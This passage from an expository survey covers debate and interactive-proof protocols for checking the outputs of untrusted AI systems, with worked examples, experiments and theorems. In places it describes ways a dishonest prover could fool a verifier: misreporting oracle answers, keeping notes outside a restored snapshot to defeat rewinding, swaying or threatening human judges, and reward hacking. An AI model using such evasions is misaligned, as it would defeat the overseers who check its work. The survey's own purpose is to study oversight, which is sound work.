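which is just under 1%. The number of checks is the same whether the computation asks ten thousand questions or ten billion.

In the vote among 99 papers, robustness requires a wide margin. If 33 papers support a claim and Alice says that most do, she has to misreport at least 17, and 25 random checks will find at least one false report with 99% probability. If 49 support it, she needs only one false report, and the same number of checks would probably miss it. Li and colleagues' protocol also excludes such close votes, by letting Bob object that the argument is too sensitive.

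Later questions can depend on earlier answers. In a literature review, for example, one judgment may decide which studies people look at next. Under the definition, when an answer changes, the computation continues from the changed answer with whatever questions now follow, and later answers count as false only if they are wrong for the questions actually asked. One bad early judgment can therefore redirect the whole review and still count as a single error, so a review that depends on such a judgment is not robust.

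Random checks are only part of the protocol. The verifier must also know that Alice didn't choose her answers after seeing which ones it would check, and that the answers really lead to the output she claims. In the simplest version:

1. Alice runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the root of a Merkle tree built from the list, which prevents her from changing it later, as in the dispute games on blockchains.
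3. She proves that she knows a list with this root on which the computation gives the claimed output. For this she uses a short cryptographic proof that Joe Kilian invented in 1992.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

Kilian's method does not work for computations that consult an oracle, but the third step avoids this problem by treating the oracle's answers as data on a list. Their truth matters only in the fourth step, where a person can judge it.

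This version is sound only against provers who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against any prover. It needs a separate proof for each layer of questions that depend on earlier answers, so the work grows with the number of layers, d. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| What the protocol assumes | Sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
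| The computation is ε-robust | Any prover | about d/ε |
| The computation is ε-robust | Provers limited to polynomial time | about 1/ε |
| The oracle is a polynomial of low degree | Provers limited to polynomial time | 1 |

The last protocol needs only one question because it uses the same fact as sum-check. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. If any answer is false, the polynomials disagree at almost every point. The protocol can work when the oracle is a database, which has a polynomial extension that someone can compute, but not when it is a person. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to predict.

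### Can redundancy make a task robust?

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people, or rephrasing the question, and taking the majority answer to make human judgments more robust. This protects against honest mistakes, but less against a liar, who can choose where to put the false answers. Suppose 1,000 judgments must all be right, and the verifier's procedure asks 99 people about each. Alice can reverse the result by changing 50 of the 99,000 answers, all on the same judgment. To find one of those 50 with 99% probability, the verifier would need about 9,100 random checks, compared with 990 if the procedure asked only one person about each judgment.

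The argument's structure must have enough redundancy that no small group of answers decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues leave open how to achieve this in general, and which realistic tasks are already robust. Their protocols also assume that the verifier has the procedure for the computation and lacks only the power to carry it out, so they do not cover tasks for which nobody can write down the procedure.

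### Rewinding the prover

Without a hash committing her to her list, Alice could change her answers as the questions came in. But the verifier may control the computer that an AI model runs on, and in October 2026 Guan and colleagues showed how to use that control instead of cryptography. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored state contains no trace of it. Barnes and colleagues got a similar effect in debates by questioning separate copies of Alice.

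Guan and colleagues call this a rewindable interactive proof. Their protocol also assumes a robust computation:

1. Alice runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the oracle's answers. She encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many symbols. She keeps the encoded record, and the verifier saves a snapshot.
2. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the record, restoring the snapshot before each request. With Alice's help, it uses them to check that the computation is correct if the recorded oracle answers are.
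3. The verifier recovers some randomly chosen questions and answers from the record and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the computation is 5%-robust, one run requires 36 questions to the oracle and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. Five runs require 180 questions and reduce this probability to at most 1 in 243. The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

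It does not hold if Alice has memory outside the snapshot. If she can write to a file on another computer, she can note each question there, read the notes after the verifier restores her, and adjust her answers to fit. The snapshot must also include the source of any random choices she makes. An AI agent with internet access would therefore not be a suitable prover unless the verifier first cut off that access.

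Because the proof doesn't use cryptography, progress in mathematics can't undermine it. Guan and colleagues point to results that AI systems produced in October 2026. If correct, these results refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some hard problems take to solve. Other researchers have shown that the results would then also give a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which some cryptography depends.

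### An experiment with up to 67 million judgments

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the task from the first debate experiment, in which a small classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. Here the classifier is the oracle. The computation runs it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether a majority of its guesses are a particular digit. The researchers varied the number of sets from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

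At every size, the verifier asked a median of between 74 and 80 questions, typically 76. The chance of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion. So few questions were enough because the computations were very robust, with a median ε of at least 0.30. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. Proving the result took Alice about 60 times as long as running the computation.

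These results provide little evidence about realistic oversight, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They selected 50 images for which the computation was robust. More importantly, the verifier didn't need Alice, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation does more than count the answers, or when it uses some answers to choose the next questions. The experiment tested neither case. The researchers also treated saving and restoring the prover as instantaneous, although copying a large model's state takes time.

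In a second experiment, they compared rewinding with cryptography on an ordinary computation without an oracle. Flock, an existing proof system, uses hashes to commit the prover to its proof. Replacing the hashes with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from a lower security requirement, because someone attacking Flock can try repeatedly in private, while a rewindable prover gets one attempt per run and the verifier sees it fail.

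### When the person checking makes mistakes

Both groups treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* starts from a different situation, in which a person questions one language model about a fixed claim and may get a check wrong. Three numbers describe each check:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly.
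- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does it correctly.
- a is a lower limit on the chance that an honest model supplies what the check requires.

In the worst case, every mistake by the person lets a false claim pass. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these chances, over all the checks it has passed, falls to a chosen level δ. By the theorem, a false claim is then accepted with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. A true claim from an honest model passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. For a review to succeed, this must be at least 1 − γ, where γ is the acceptable risk of rejecting a true claim. More checks make it easier to reach δ but harder to keep the risk within γ, since every check is another chance for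 a mistake.

The main example is a conference organiser who asks a language model for a timetable. The model claims that its timetable for ten sessions has no conflicts. Each session must suit its speakers and its room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid clashes over speakers and over rooms, which makes 10 + 90 = 100 requirements. The organiser has time for 20 checks, each on a requirement picked at random, and does each one correctly with probability 0.9. If the timetable has a single conflict, a check finds it with probability at least 0.9/100, so a false claim passes with probability at most 0.991. To bring δ down to 5%, the timetable has to pass 332 checks, because

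0.991³³² ≈ 0.0497.

With only 20 rounds, the organiser must reject every timetable, good or bad. If the organiser picks at random in only one round in five and follows up suspicions in the rest, the number of rounds needed rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything.

More time would not fix this review. With c = 0.9, the guaranteed chance that a good timetable passes 332 checks is below one in a thousand trillion, even if the model always replies perfectly. With a person this unreliable, a third check would bring the guarantee for true claims below 80%. Robustness would not fix the problem either, because the organiser would still need 66 checks even if every bad timetable broke at least 5 of the 100 requirements.

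The method works better when each check is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices A and B and claims that the result is C. The verifier picks a random list t of zeros and ones, computes A(Bt) and Ct, and compares them. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B and exposes a wrong C at least half the time, a result Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. In an example with δ = 5% and γ = 10%, five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. With four, the risk of accepting a false result is about 6.5%, and with six, a mistake is too likely to cause the rejection of a true one.

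Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but in this example the person makes a mistake about 6.2% of the time, above the 5% limit. That comparison depends on how much harder the full multiplication is assumed to be. Halving its assumed mental load lowers the risk of a mistake to about 3.4%, and the full check then also meets both targets.

Nobody has measured these error rates with people. An average from a trial would not be enough, because c has to hold for every check and against every way the model might reply. A dishonest model could present entirely accurate evidence in a way that makes the person more likely to misread it.

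## What is lost when the AI's answer is not a proof?

The conference organiser's review fails because a person has to do the checking. If a computer can do all the checking, an AI system's answer can be a certificate in the full sense, even if nobody trusts the system. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he does not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime.

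VP ≠ VNP concerns two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of the grid are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Polynomially many additions and multiplications are enough to compute the determinant of an n × n grid, but the theorem implies that they are not enough to compute the permanent.

In the same week, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the question was whether one can always walk along the edges from one corner to any other in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proof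 checker Lean accepted the disproof, as it did Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

People can rely on such a proof without reading it. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits he has not read the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose Lean version has 17 million lines.

Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, treats an unreviewed AI-generated proof like one from someone trying to deceive the user. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called Comparator for such cases. The user writes the theorem in her own file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sealed-off environment, runs it through Lean's kernel (the core program that checks each step), and confirms that it proves the theorem in her file. Reservoir, a site that lists Lean software, describes the supplier of the proof, in effect a prover, as "a party trying to convince you".

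The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off environment. This trust is not always deserved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that Lean has already had one bug that affected soundness. But every theorem relies on the same few programs, so people can examine them once and reuse them.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

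The user also has to state the right theorem, and no proof checker can confirm that she has. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false.

That slip would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement could pass. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version has "numbers" instead of "primes", Lean will accept a trivial proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can give any statement the name "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the natural numbers so that a different claim looks like Fermat's Last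 Theorem.

Sometimes the formal theorem covers less than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. By Xena's count, 290 of their theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

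A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with the theorem it is meant to express. But the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists. This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

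### Rules and words for an ordinary question

Suppose an AI system recommends penicillin for a patient with a sore throat. Alice defends the recommendation and Bob attacks it. Even if Alice can answer everything Bob says, her strategy is not a proof in the way that a winning strategy in Lorenzen's game is.

In Lorenzen's game, a table lists every way to attack a statement. No such table exists for "this patient should take penicillin". Bob might ask about allergies, other medicines, or whether the infection would clear up without treatment. As long as someone can think of a new kind of objection, nobody can show that Alice has an answer to all of them. A hospital could limit the objections to a written checklist, but then a winning strategy would show only that Alice can answer the objections on that list.

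The words also have to keep their meaning. The meaning of "the iceberg" changed during the physics debate, and the meaning of "allergic" can change too. The patient's record may call her allergic because penicillin once upset her stomach, and Bob may cite the record as evidence of a dangerous immune reaction.

Catta, Moot and Retoré (2020), in *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment*, restore both conditions for the narrower question of whether a sentence follows from a short text. A program called Grail translates French sentences into logical formulas. Then, in a version of Lorenzen's game for classical logic, a proponent defends the claim that the text implies the sentence. They prove that winning strategies match valid formulas in this version too, and apply the method to examples from FraCaS, a standard collection of such problems.

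Facts about what words mean enter the game as extra premises. For instance, if the text says that a cash machine ate someone's credit card, the premise that whatever eats is animate would let the proponent prove that the machine is animate. Catta and colleagues mention the cash machine and say that their system can handle metaphors, but somebody has to supply the premises for this. The translation, like a statement in Lean, also may not match the intended meaning, and if Grail misreads the sentence, the strategy proves a different claim.

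### Facts that nobody can simply look up

Hintikka's games end with a check of the facts, and the rollups' dispute games end with a check of one step of a computation. A debate about the sore throat might end at the claim "she has a streptococcal infection". A test can miss the bacteria, or find them in someone whose sore throat has another cause. Other claims have no test at all, such as whether a slightly faster recovery is worth a small risk of side effects. A debate that ends at such a claim can only rest on somebody's judgment. The protocols with an oracle can use that judgment, but they then certify agreement with the people who made it.

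### When one more fact reverses the answer

Suppose Bob grants that a patient has a streptococcal infection and that everyone with such an infection should take penicillin. Alice can then prove that this patient should take it. If Bob grants another premise, all her moves remain legal, because the rules let her repeat the atomic statements he has granted and he has withdrawn none of them. Her strategy therefore still wins, whatever else turns out to be true.

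If the patient turns out to have a dangerous allergy, Alice's proof is still valid, but its premise about "everyone" was false. A doctor would have said that the premise normally holds. Logicians call reasoning from what normally holds nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can defeat a good inference. Alice could try to list all the exceptions, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. Without a complete list, a new fact could still defeat her argument, so its value depends on how well Bob has searched for exceptions.

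An argument made of good steps may still be bad, because the small chances of error in each step accumulate. This limits the length of an ordinary argument but not of a proof.

In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes explains why deduction is much stricter than everyday reasoning. She describes a proof as a dialogue between Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and Sceptic, who grants the premises and then looks for counterexamples. Any exception to a step gives Sceptic a possible counterexample, so Prover is safe only if every step holds without exception. The two also cooperate, because Sceptic's requests for explanation help Prover make each step clear. On this account, people reason deductively when they have to satisfy an unusually demanding critic, and much of the advice patients need from medicine would not satisfy one.

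### Elenchus

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) adapts this kind of dialogue to inferences that can have exceptions. A person states what they accept and what they deny about a subject. A language model then flags "tensions", sets of these commitments and denials that appear incompatible. The person can accept a tension and withdraw or refine a statement, or reject the model's objection. The system records an inference only if the person accepts the tension behind it, so a false objection that the person rejects wastes a turn but does not enter the record.

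Allen tried Elenchus on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from. An expert who had helped edit the standard answered the questions. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. The expert claimed that a relation called "wasDerivedFrom" was enough to show that two records describe the same thing in different contexts. Under questioning, he withdrew the claim, because that relation does not even carry over from one link of a chain to the next. The dialogue ended with 19 commitments and nine accepted inferences.

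Six of the seven challenges matched design problems in a published history of the standard, which was based on 8,820 emails and the records of 152 teleconferences. This suggests that the model's questions were sensible, but it does not show that the model can find problems an expert has missed. Allen calls the case study illustrative. If the model misses a tension, neither side can see the resulting gap.

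Allen then used a theorem prover to test the recorded inferences, and found that adding a premise could defeat them and that the answers to different challenges were logically independent. He interprets both results as reflecting the standard's design, but they follow largely from how he defines the record. Apart from trivial cases, an inference between basic statements counts only if the expert accepted exactly that combination. Adding any unexamined premise, even an irrelevant one, therefore removes the inference, and two answers count as independent if nobody proposed a link between them.

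Elenchus gives the person a public record of what they have accepted and why. But Allen makes the person the authority on which inferences hold, so a position can survive every challenge and still be false.

### Can people judge one step at a time?

New premises cannot invalidate a proof, so a checker can examine each step without looking at the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge ordinary arguments the same way.

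An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a small tree of sub-claims and quotations to support the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

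The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Without arguments, people could not tell the true claims from the false ones. With argument trees averaging about four steps, the best rule accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. This rule was very strict, since it rejected a step if almost any judge gave it a probability below 23%.

Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, so the result is probably better than it would be on new arguments. A more ordinary rule accepted a step if the 25th percentile of the estimates for that step was above 50%. It let through nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, so it was right less than 60% of the time. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe claims, even false ones the expert had invented.

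Some of the mistakes came from missing context. Quotations calling a film's activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was spread across the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. Ought describes a general pattern in which a claim could be more than 60% likely given a quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the quotation and the full review.

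In another case, the reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere. The claim was that he was glad its political statement was spreading, but he admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference, and no quotation could show it. Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not yet tested either. Larger trees would make each step easier to judge, but they would not help if a step looks right only because the judge cannot see the fact that disproves it.

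### When the judge is a person or another model

A verifier that follows fixed rules gives the same verdict however confidently Alice speaks, but her confidence may sway a human judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that a debater could even try bribes or threats, which would not have to be real as long as the judge believed them.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are a middle case. Their terms have fixed definitions and their steps should have no exceptions, but a reader has to decide whether each step is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a language model to do this. The model lists the errors in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the model were rewarded only for the right score, it could score a bad proof correctly but invent the errors. They therefore trained a second model to check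 whether the listed errors were real, and also rewarded the first model for passing this check. They then used the first model to train a model that writes proofs.

The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students, so grading the critiques seems compatible with excellent mathematics. But the second grader is also a trained model and may overlook the same mistakes as the first. Prose proofs do contain mistakes. Xena reports that three of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none came with Lean code.

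### How the best debater can win with the wrong answer

A careful judge who isn't swayed by flattery can also reach the wrong verdict. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They take turns revealing one at a time, up to N each, and cannot lie. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common each feature is and updates them correctly on what the debaters reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

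Suppose the question is whether penicillin is safe for a patient, and that it is safe only if five conditions all hold. In this case they do. The judge initially considers each condition as likely to hold as not, independently of the others. Alice says the drug is safe and Bob says it isn't, and each may reveal two facts. Alice shows that two of the conditions hold. Bob mentions the patient's height and eye colour. The chance that the other three conditions hold is

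½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8,

so the judge ends up 87.5% sure that the drug is unsafe. Bob wins with the wrong answer, although he has said nothing false and neither debater could have played better.

| Facts each debater may reveal | Judge's final probability that the drug is safe | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | Bob |
| 3 | 1/4 | Bob |
| 4 | 1/2 | Neither |
| 5 | 1 | Alice |

If the debaters could state any probability as their answer and each could reveal two features, both would do best to answer 1/8, which is not the true answer. Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters always give the right answer if each can reveal as many features as the answer depends on. If each can reveal one feature fewer than that, the error can be as large as possible.

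This example depends on two features of the model. First, the judge treats the revealed facts as though nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge would realize that Bob would have named any failed condition, and would take his silence as evidence that the drug is safe. That inference is only as reliable as Bob's knowledge of the patient.

Second, the debaters can reveal features but cannot make larger claims. If Alice could claim that all five conditions hold, and Bob then had to name one that fails, the judge could check that single condition and Alice would win. Claims like this let a weak judge settle the prime count, and Kovařík and Carey think they are critical to the success of debate.

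Bob can also waste Alice's turns. Suppose he reveals that the patient takes a medicine that sometimes interacts with penicillin. Alice then has to use a turn to explain that the dose is too low to matter. If answering each objection requires three facts, each one uses up three of her turns, and she may run out before she has made her own case.

Weighing independent pieces of evidence avoids some of these problems, but the judge can still stop too early. Suppose there are ten arguments for a treatment and three against. Each argument for it doubles the odds that it works, and each argument against halves them. A judge who starts at even odds and hears all thirteen arguments ends at 2⁷, or 128 to 1, in favour. If each debater may make only three arguments, the arguments cancel out and the judge stays at even odds.

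Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap their speaking order, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a debate that passes this test can still be unreliable. In the penicillin example, the judge ends at 1/8 whoever speaks first.

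## Does training by debate produce a winning strategy?

The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model and in the complexity theorems play as well as possible. A trained model may play much worse, even where a perfect strategy exists. By Zermelo's argument, one side has a winning strategy at Go under rules that exclude draws and endless repetition, but nobody knows what it is. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97% of the games. The opponents did not play Go well, but they could trick KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo too, and the weakness remained after KataGo had trained against the attack.

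A network's weights fix how likely it is to make each move in each position, so in one sense its strategy is already written down. A sceptic can check a Skolem function by substituting it into the formula, but with a large network and a human judge, the sceptic can only sample the network's moves. Suppose a model wins all of 1,000 test debates. Since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, the sceptic can be 95% confident that it would lose at most about 0.3% of debates drawn in the same way. This bound applies only to the kinds of questions and opponents in the test. KataGo, for example, would have looked almost unbeatable in a test against strong human players, even though programs trained to exploit its weaknesses can beat it.

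### Learning from verdicts alone

Lechner and colleagues ask whether debaters can learn to give right answers if all they ever see is the judge's verdicts. Earlier theory mostly assumed a known judge and worked out who would win. In their own model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges, and each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and Alice answers yes or no.
2. Alice and Bob exchange arguments.
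3. The judge announces which answer the transcript supports.

Nobody tells the debaters whether Alice's answer was true. Lechner and colleagues count her wrong answers over T rounds.

The count depends on what each debater tries to minimise. Suppose there is only one question, and Alice can support her answer with either a decisive argument or a weak one. If she uses the decisive argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the weak one, the judge announces whichever answer Bob names. Alice starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only when she loses. If Bob always disputes her answer, every bad combination loses the first time she tries it, and she loses 1.5 times on average before finding the right one. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the false answer and the weak argument,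 in which case she wins every round and never corrects herself.

Agreeing with Alice is optimal for Bob if he wants to minimise his worst-case losses, because in the worst case she makes the decisive argument every time and he loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that he minimise regret, which leaves out the rounds he could not have won. This gives him a reason to dispute everything he can. They prove that the number of wrong answers Alice gives is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

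Even debaters who minimise regret may fail to learn. In another example, the judge always announces the true answer to one special question, whatever the debaters say. The true answer to every other question is no, but to win on those questions Alice has to guess which of two arguments will work. A hostile Bob beats her half the time there, so no strategy can guarantee her fewer than T/2 losses on average over T rounds. Any strategy that meets this bound counts as optimal, including one that tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up. If only the special question comes up, an Alice who uses that strategy is wrong in half the rounds. Two cooperating debaters would learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

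Lechner and colleagues take this as a sign that cooperating debaters deserve more study. But an opposed Alice could also learn from that first verdict without raising her worst-case regret. The example shows only that a worst-case objective may give her no reason to learn, not that opposition prevents learning. Cooperation also requires debaters to aim for the right answer, and a sceptic has no reason to assume that they do.

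### What wrong verdicts cost

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee if every verdict is right. They then let the judge give k wrong verdicts.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each round. If k of these answers are wrong, a good algorithm makes at most

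k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L plays the part of d. Each wrong answer therefore costs the learner about one mistake. In debate, some sets of possible judges force every learner to make at least on the order of k × d mistakes.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge that it is, and the debaters don't know which. No argument does if the answer is no. The debaters can test two arguments per round. With a reliable judge, they learn the answer within 2d rounds, and they make only d mistakes by alternating between yes and no until then. If the judge instead wrongly says no the first k times the convincing argument comes up, the debaters have to try each argument k + 1 times. Until they have tried the convincing one that many times, the record is the same as it would be if the answer were no.

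With d = 10 and k = 100, the debaters give about 1,000 wrong answers on average in the first 4,000 rounds, or about 25%, although the judge is wrong in at most 2.5% of those rounds. No set of judges is much worse than this, because a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

The judge in this proof errs at the most damaging moments, but random errors can also do great harm. In another example, every question has the same answer, and three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge instead announces the false answer in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, the share of correct verdicts falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½. The verdicts are then no better than coin tosses, and debaters can't learn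 the answer from them with any strategy.

Errors in both directions would do less damage. If a random third of the verdicts were reversed, 7/12 of all verdicts would still be correct, and the majority would eventually settle on the true answer.

### Approaching equilibrium by repeated play

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study debaters who already have help finding good replies. Each player repeatedly chooses one of N possible statements, and a fixed table gives the rewards for every pair of choices. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by making the best single statement every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

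A natural method is to choose whatever would have done best against everything the opponent has played so far, but this makes a player predictable. Suppose Bob secretly picks 0 or 1, and Alice wins if she picks the same number. If Bob knows her method, he can work out her next choice and beat her every time, even though either always picking 0 or always picking 1 would have won her at least half the rounds. Adding random noise to each option's past score before choosing the best fixes this, and regret over T rounds is then of order √(T ln N).

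The logarithm is essential because N is enormous. For statements of 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but ln N is only 693. If we ignore constants, the average regret falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds.

This guarantee holds only if the table of rewards stays the same, as it might for one question and one consistent judge. Each player also needs an oracle that finds the best of the N statements, with the noise included, in a single step. Against an obfuscated argument, the best statement would name a flaw that nobody can find. The guarantee covers the average of all the rounds, but a developer would normally deploy the last version of a model. To play the average, the developer would have to keep the earlier versions and choose among them at random.

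Lechner and colleagues add that this approach assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. The theory is easier to apply if honest play is a dominant strategy, as in Li and colleagues' protocol.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) extends the method to games in which a small, unknown set of good statements always does better than the rest. The computing time then does not depend on the total number of statements. Its conclusion lists a version that large language models could use as future work.

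### When is an equilibrium a proof system?

Reaching an equilibrium is useful only if the equilibria are good. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, examined this for a prover and a verifier that are both neural networks in training. Training rewards the verifier for right answers and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that spot. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

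Whether an equilibrium has to look like this depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the question.

| Order of play | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, then sees the question | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover commits first | No | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
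| The verifier sees the question before committing | No | The verifier just adopts the right answer to that question |

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the prover may send random coordinates while the verifier ignores them. The prover gains nothing by switching to useful coordinates if the verifier ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading random ones, so this is an equilibrium even though the verifier learns nothing from the prover.

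Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that even the favourable order depends on restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same question. They also proved a more general result for a game with several rounds of messages: if a problem has a valid proof system, then a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier committing first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar theorem for a game with one helpful and one "sneaky" prover.

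In Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem, the players' objectives depend on the verifier's worst-case error, which is its chance of error on the question it handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average error instead. If a verifier checks a million programs and always accepts one faulty program but judges the rest correctly, its average error is one in a million and its worst-case error is 100%. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for questions the verifier gets wrong, but this player must be able to produce any possible question.

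A Stackelberg equilibrium is also hard to train for. Each update to the verifier has to account for how the prover will adapt to it, and calculating this exactly is intractable for large networks. In practice, developers can make the prover learn faster than the verifier, so that the prover has roughly adapted before the verifier changes again.

Hammond and Adam-Day did not use these more advanced methods in their experiments. They trained GPT-4o to persuade the smaller GPT-4o-mini about whether programs contained bugs, and in the best protocols the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. They warn against treating such methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety. A debate with human judges is even further from the theorem's setting, because nobody optimises the judge.

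### Four claims a developer would have to defend

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In this paper's setting, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent by debate before this work begins and keep training it during the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists four claims that the safety case needs.

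The developer must first show that training has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. To do this, the developer needs a proof that models of realistic size can reach such an equilibrium, signs that training has stopped improving the models, and reasons to think there are no better strategies that training failed to find.

Google DeepMind tested whether debate training converges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to solve mathematics problems as Alice and criticise the solutions as Bob, with a weaker model as judge. A steady win rate is weak evidence of convergence, because both players may be improving at the same pace. The researchers therefore played each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for about the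 first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, and neither improved consistently after that.

This is good evidence that training had levelled off, but better strategies may still have existed. When the researchers trained Bob on the true answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the model was capable of more. When they rewarded him instead for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

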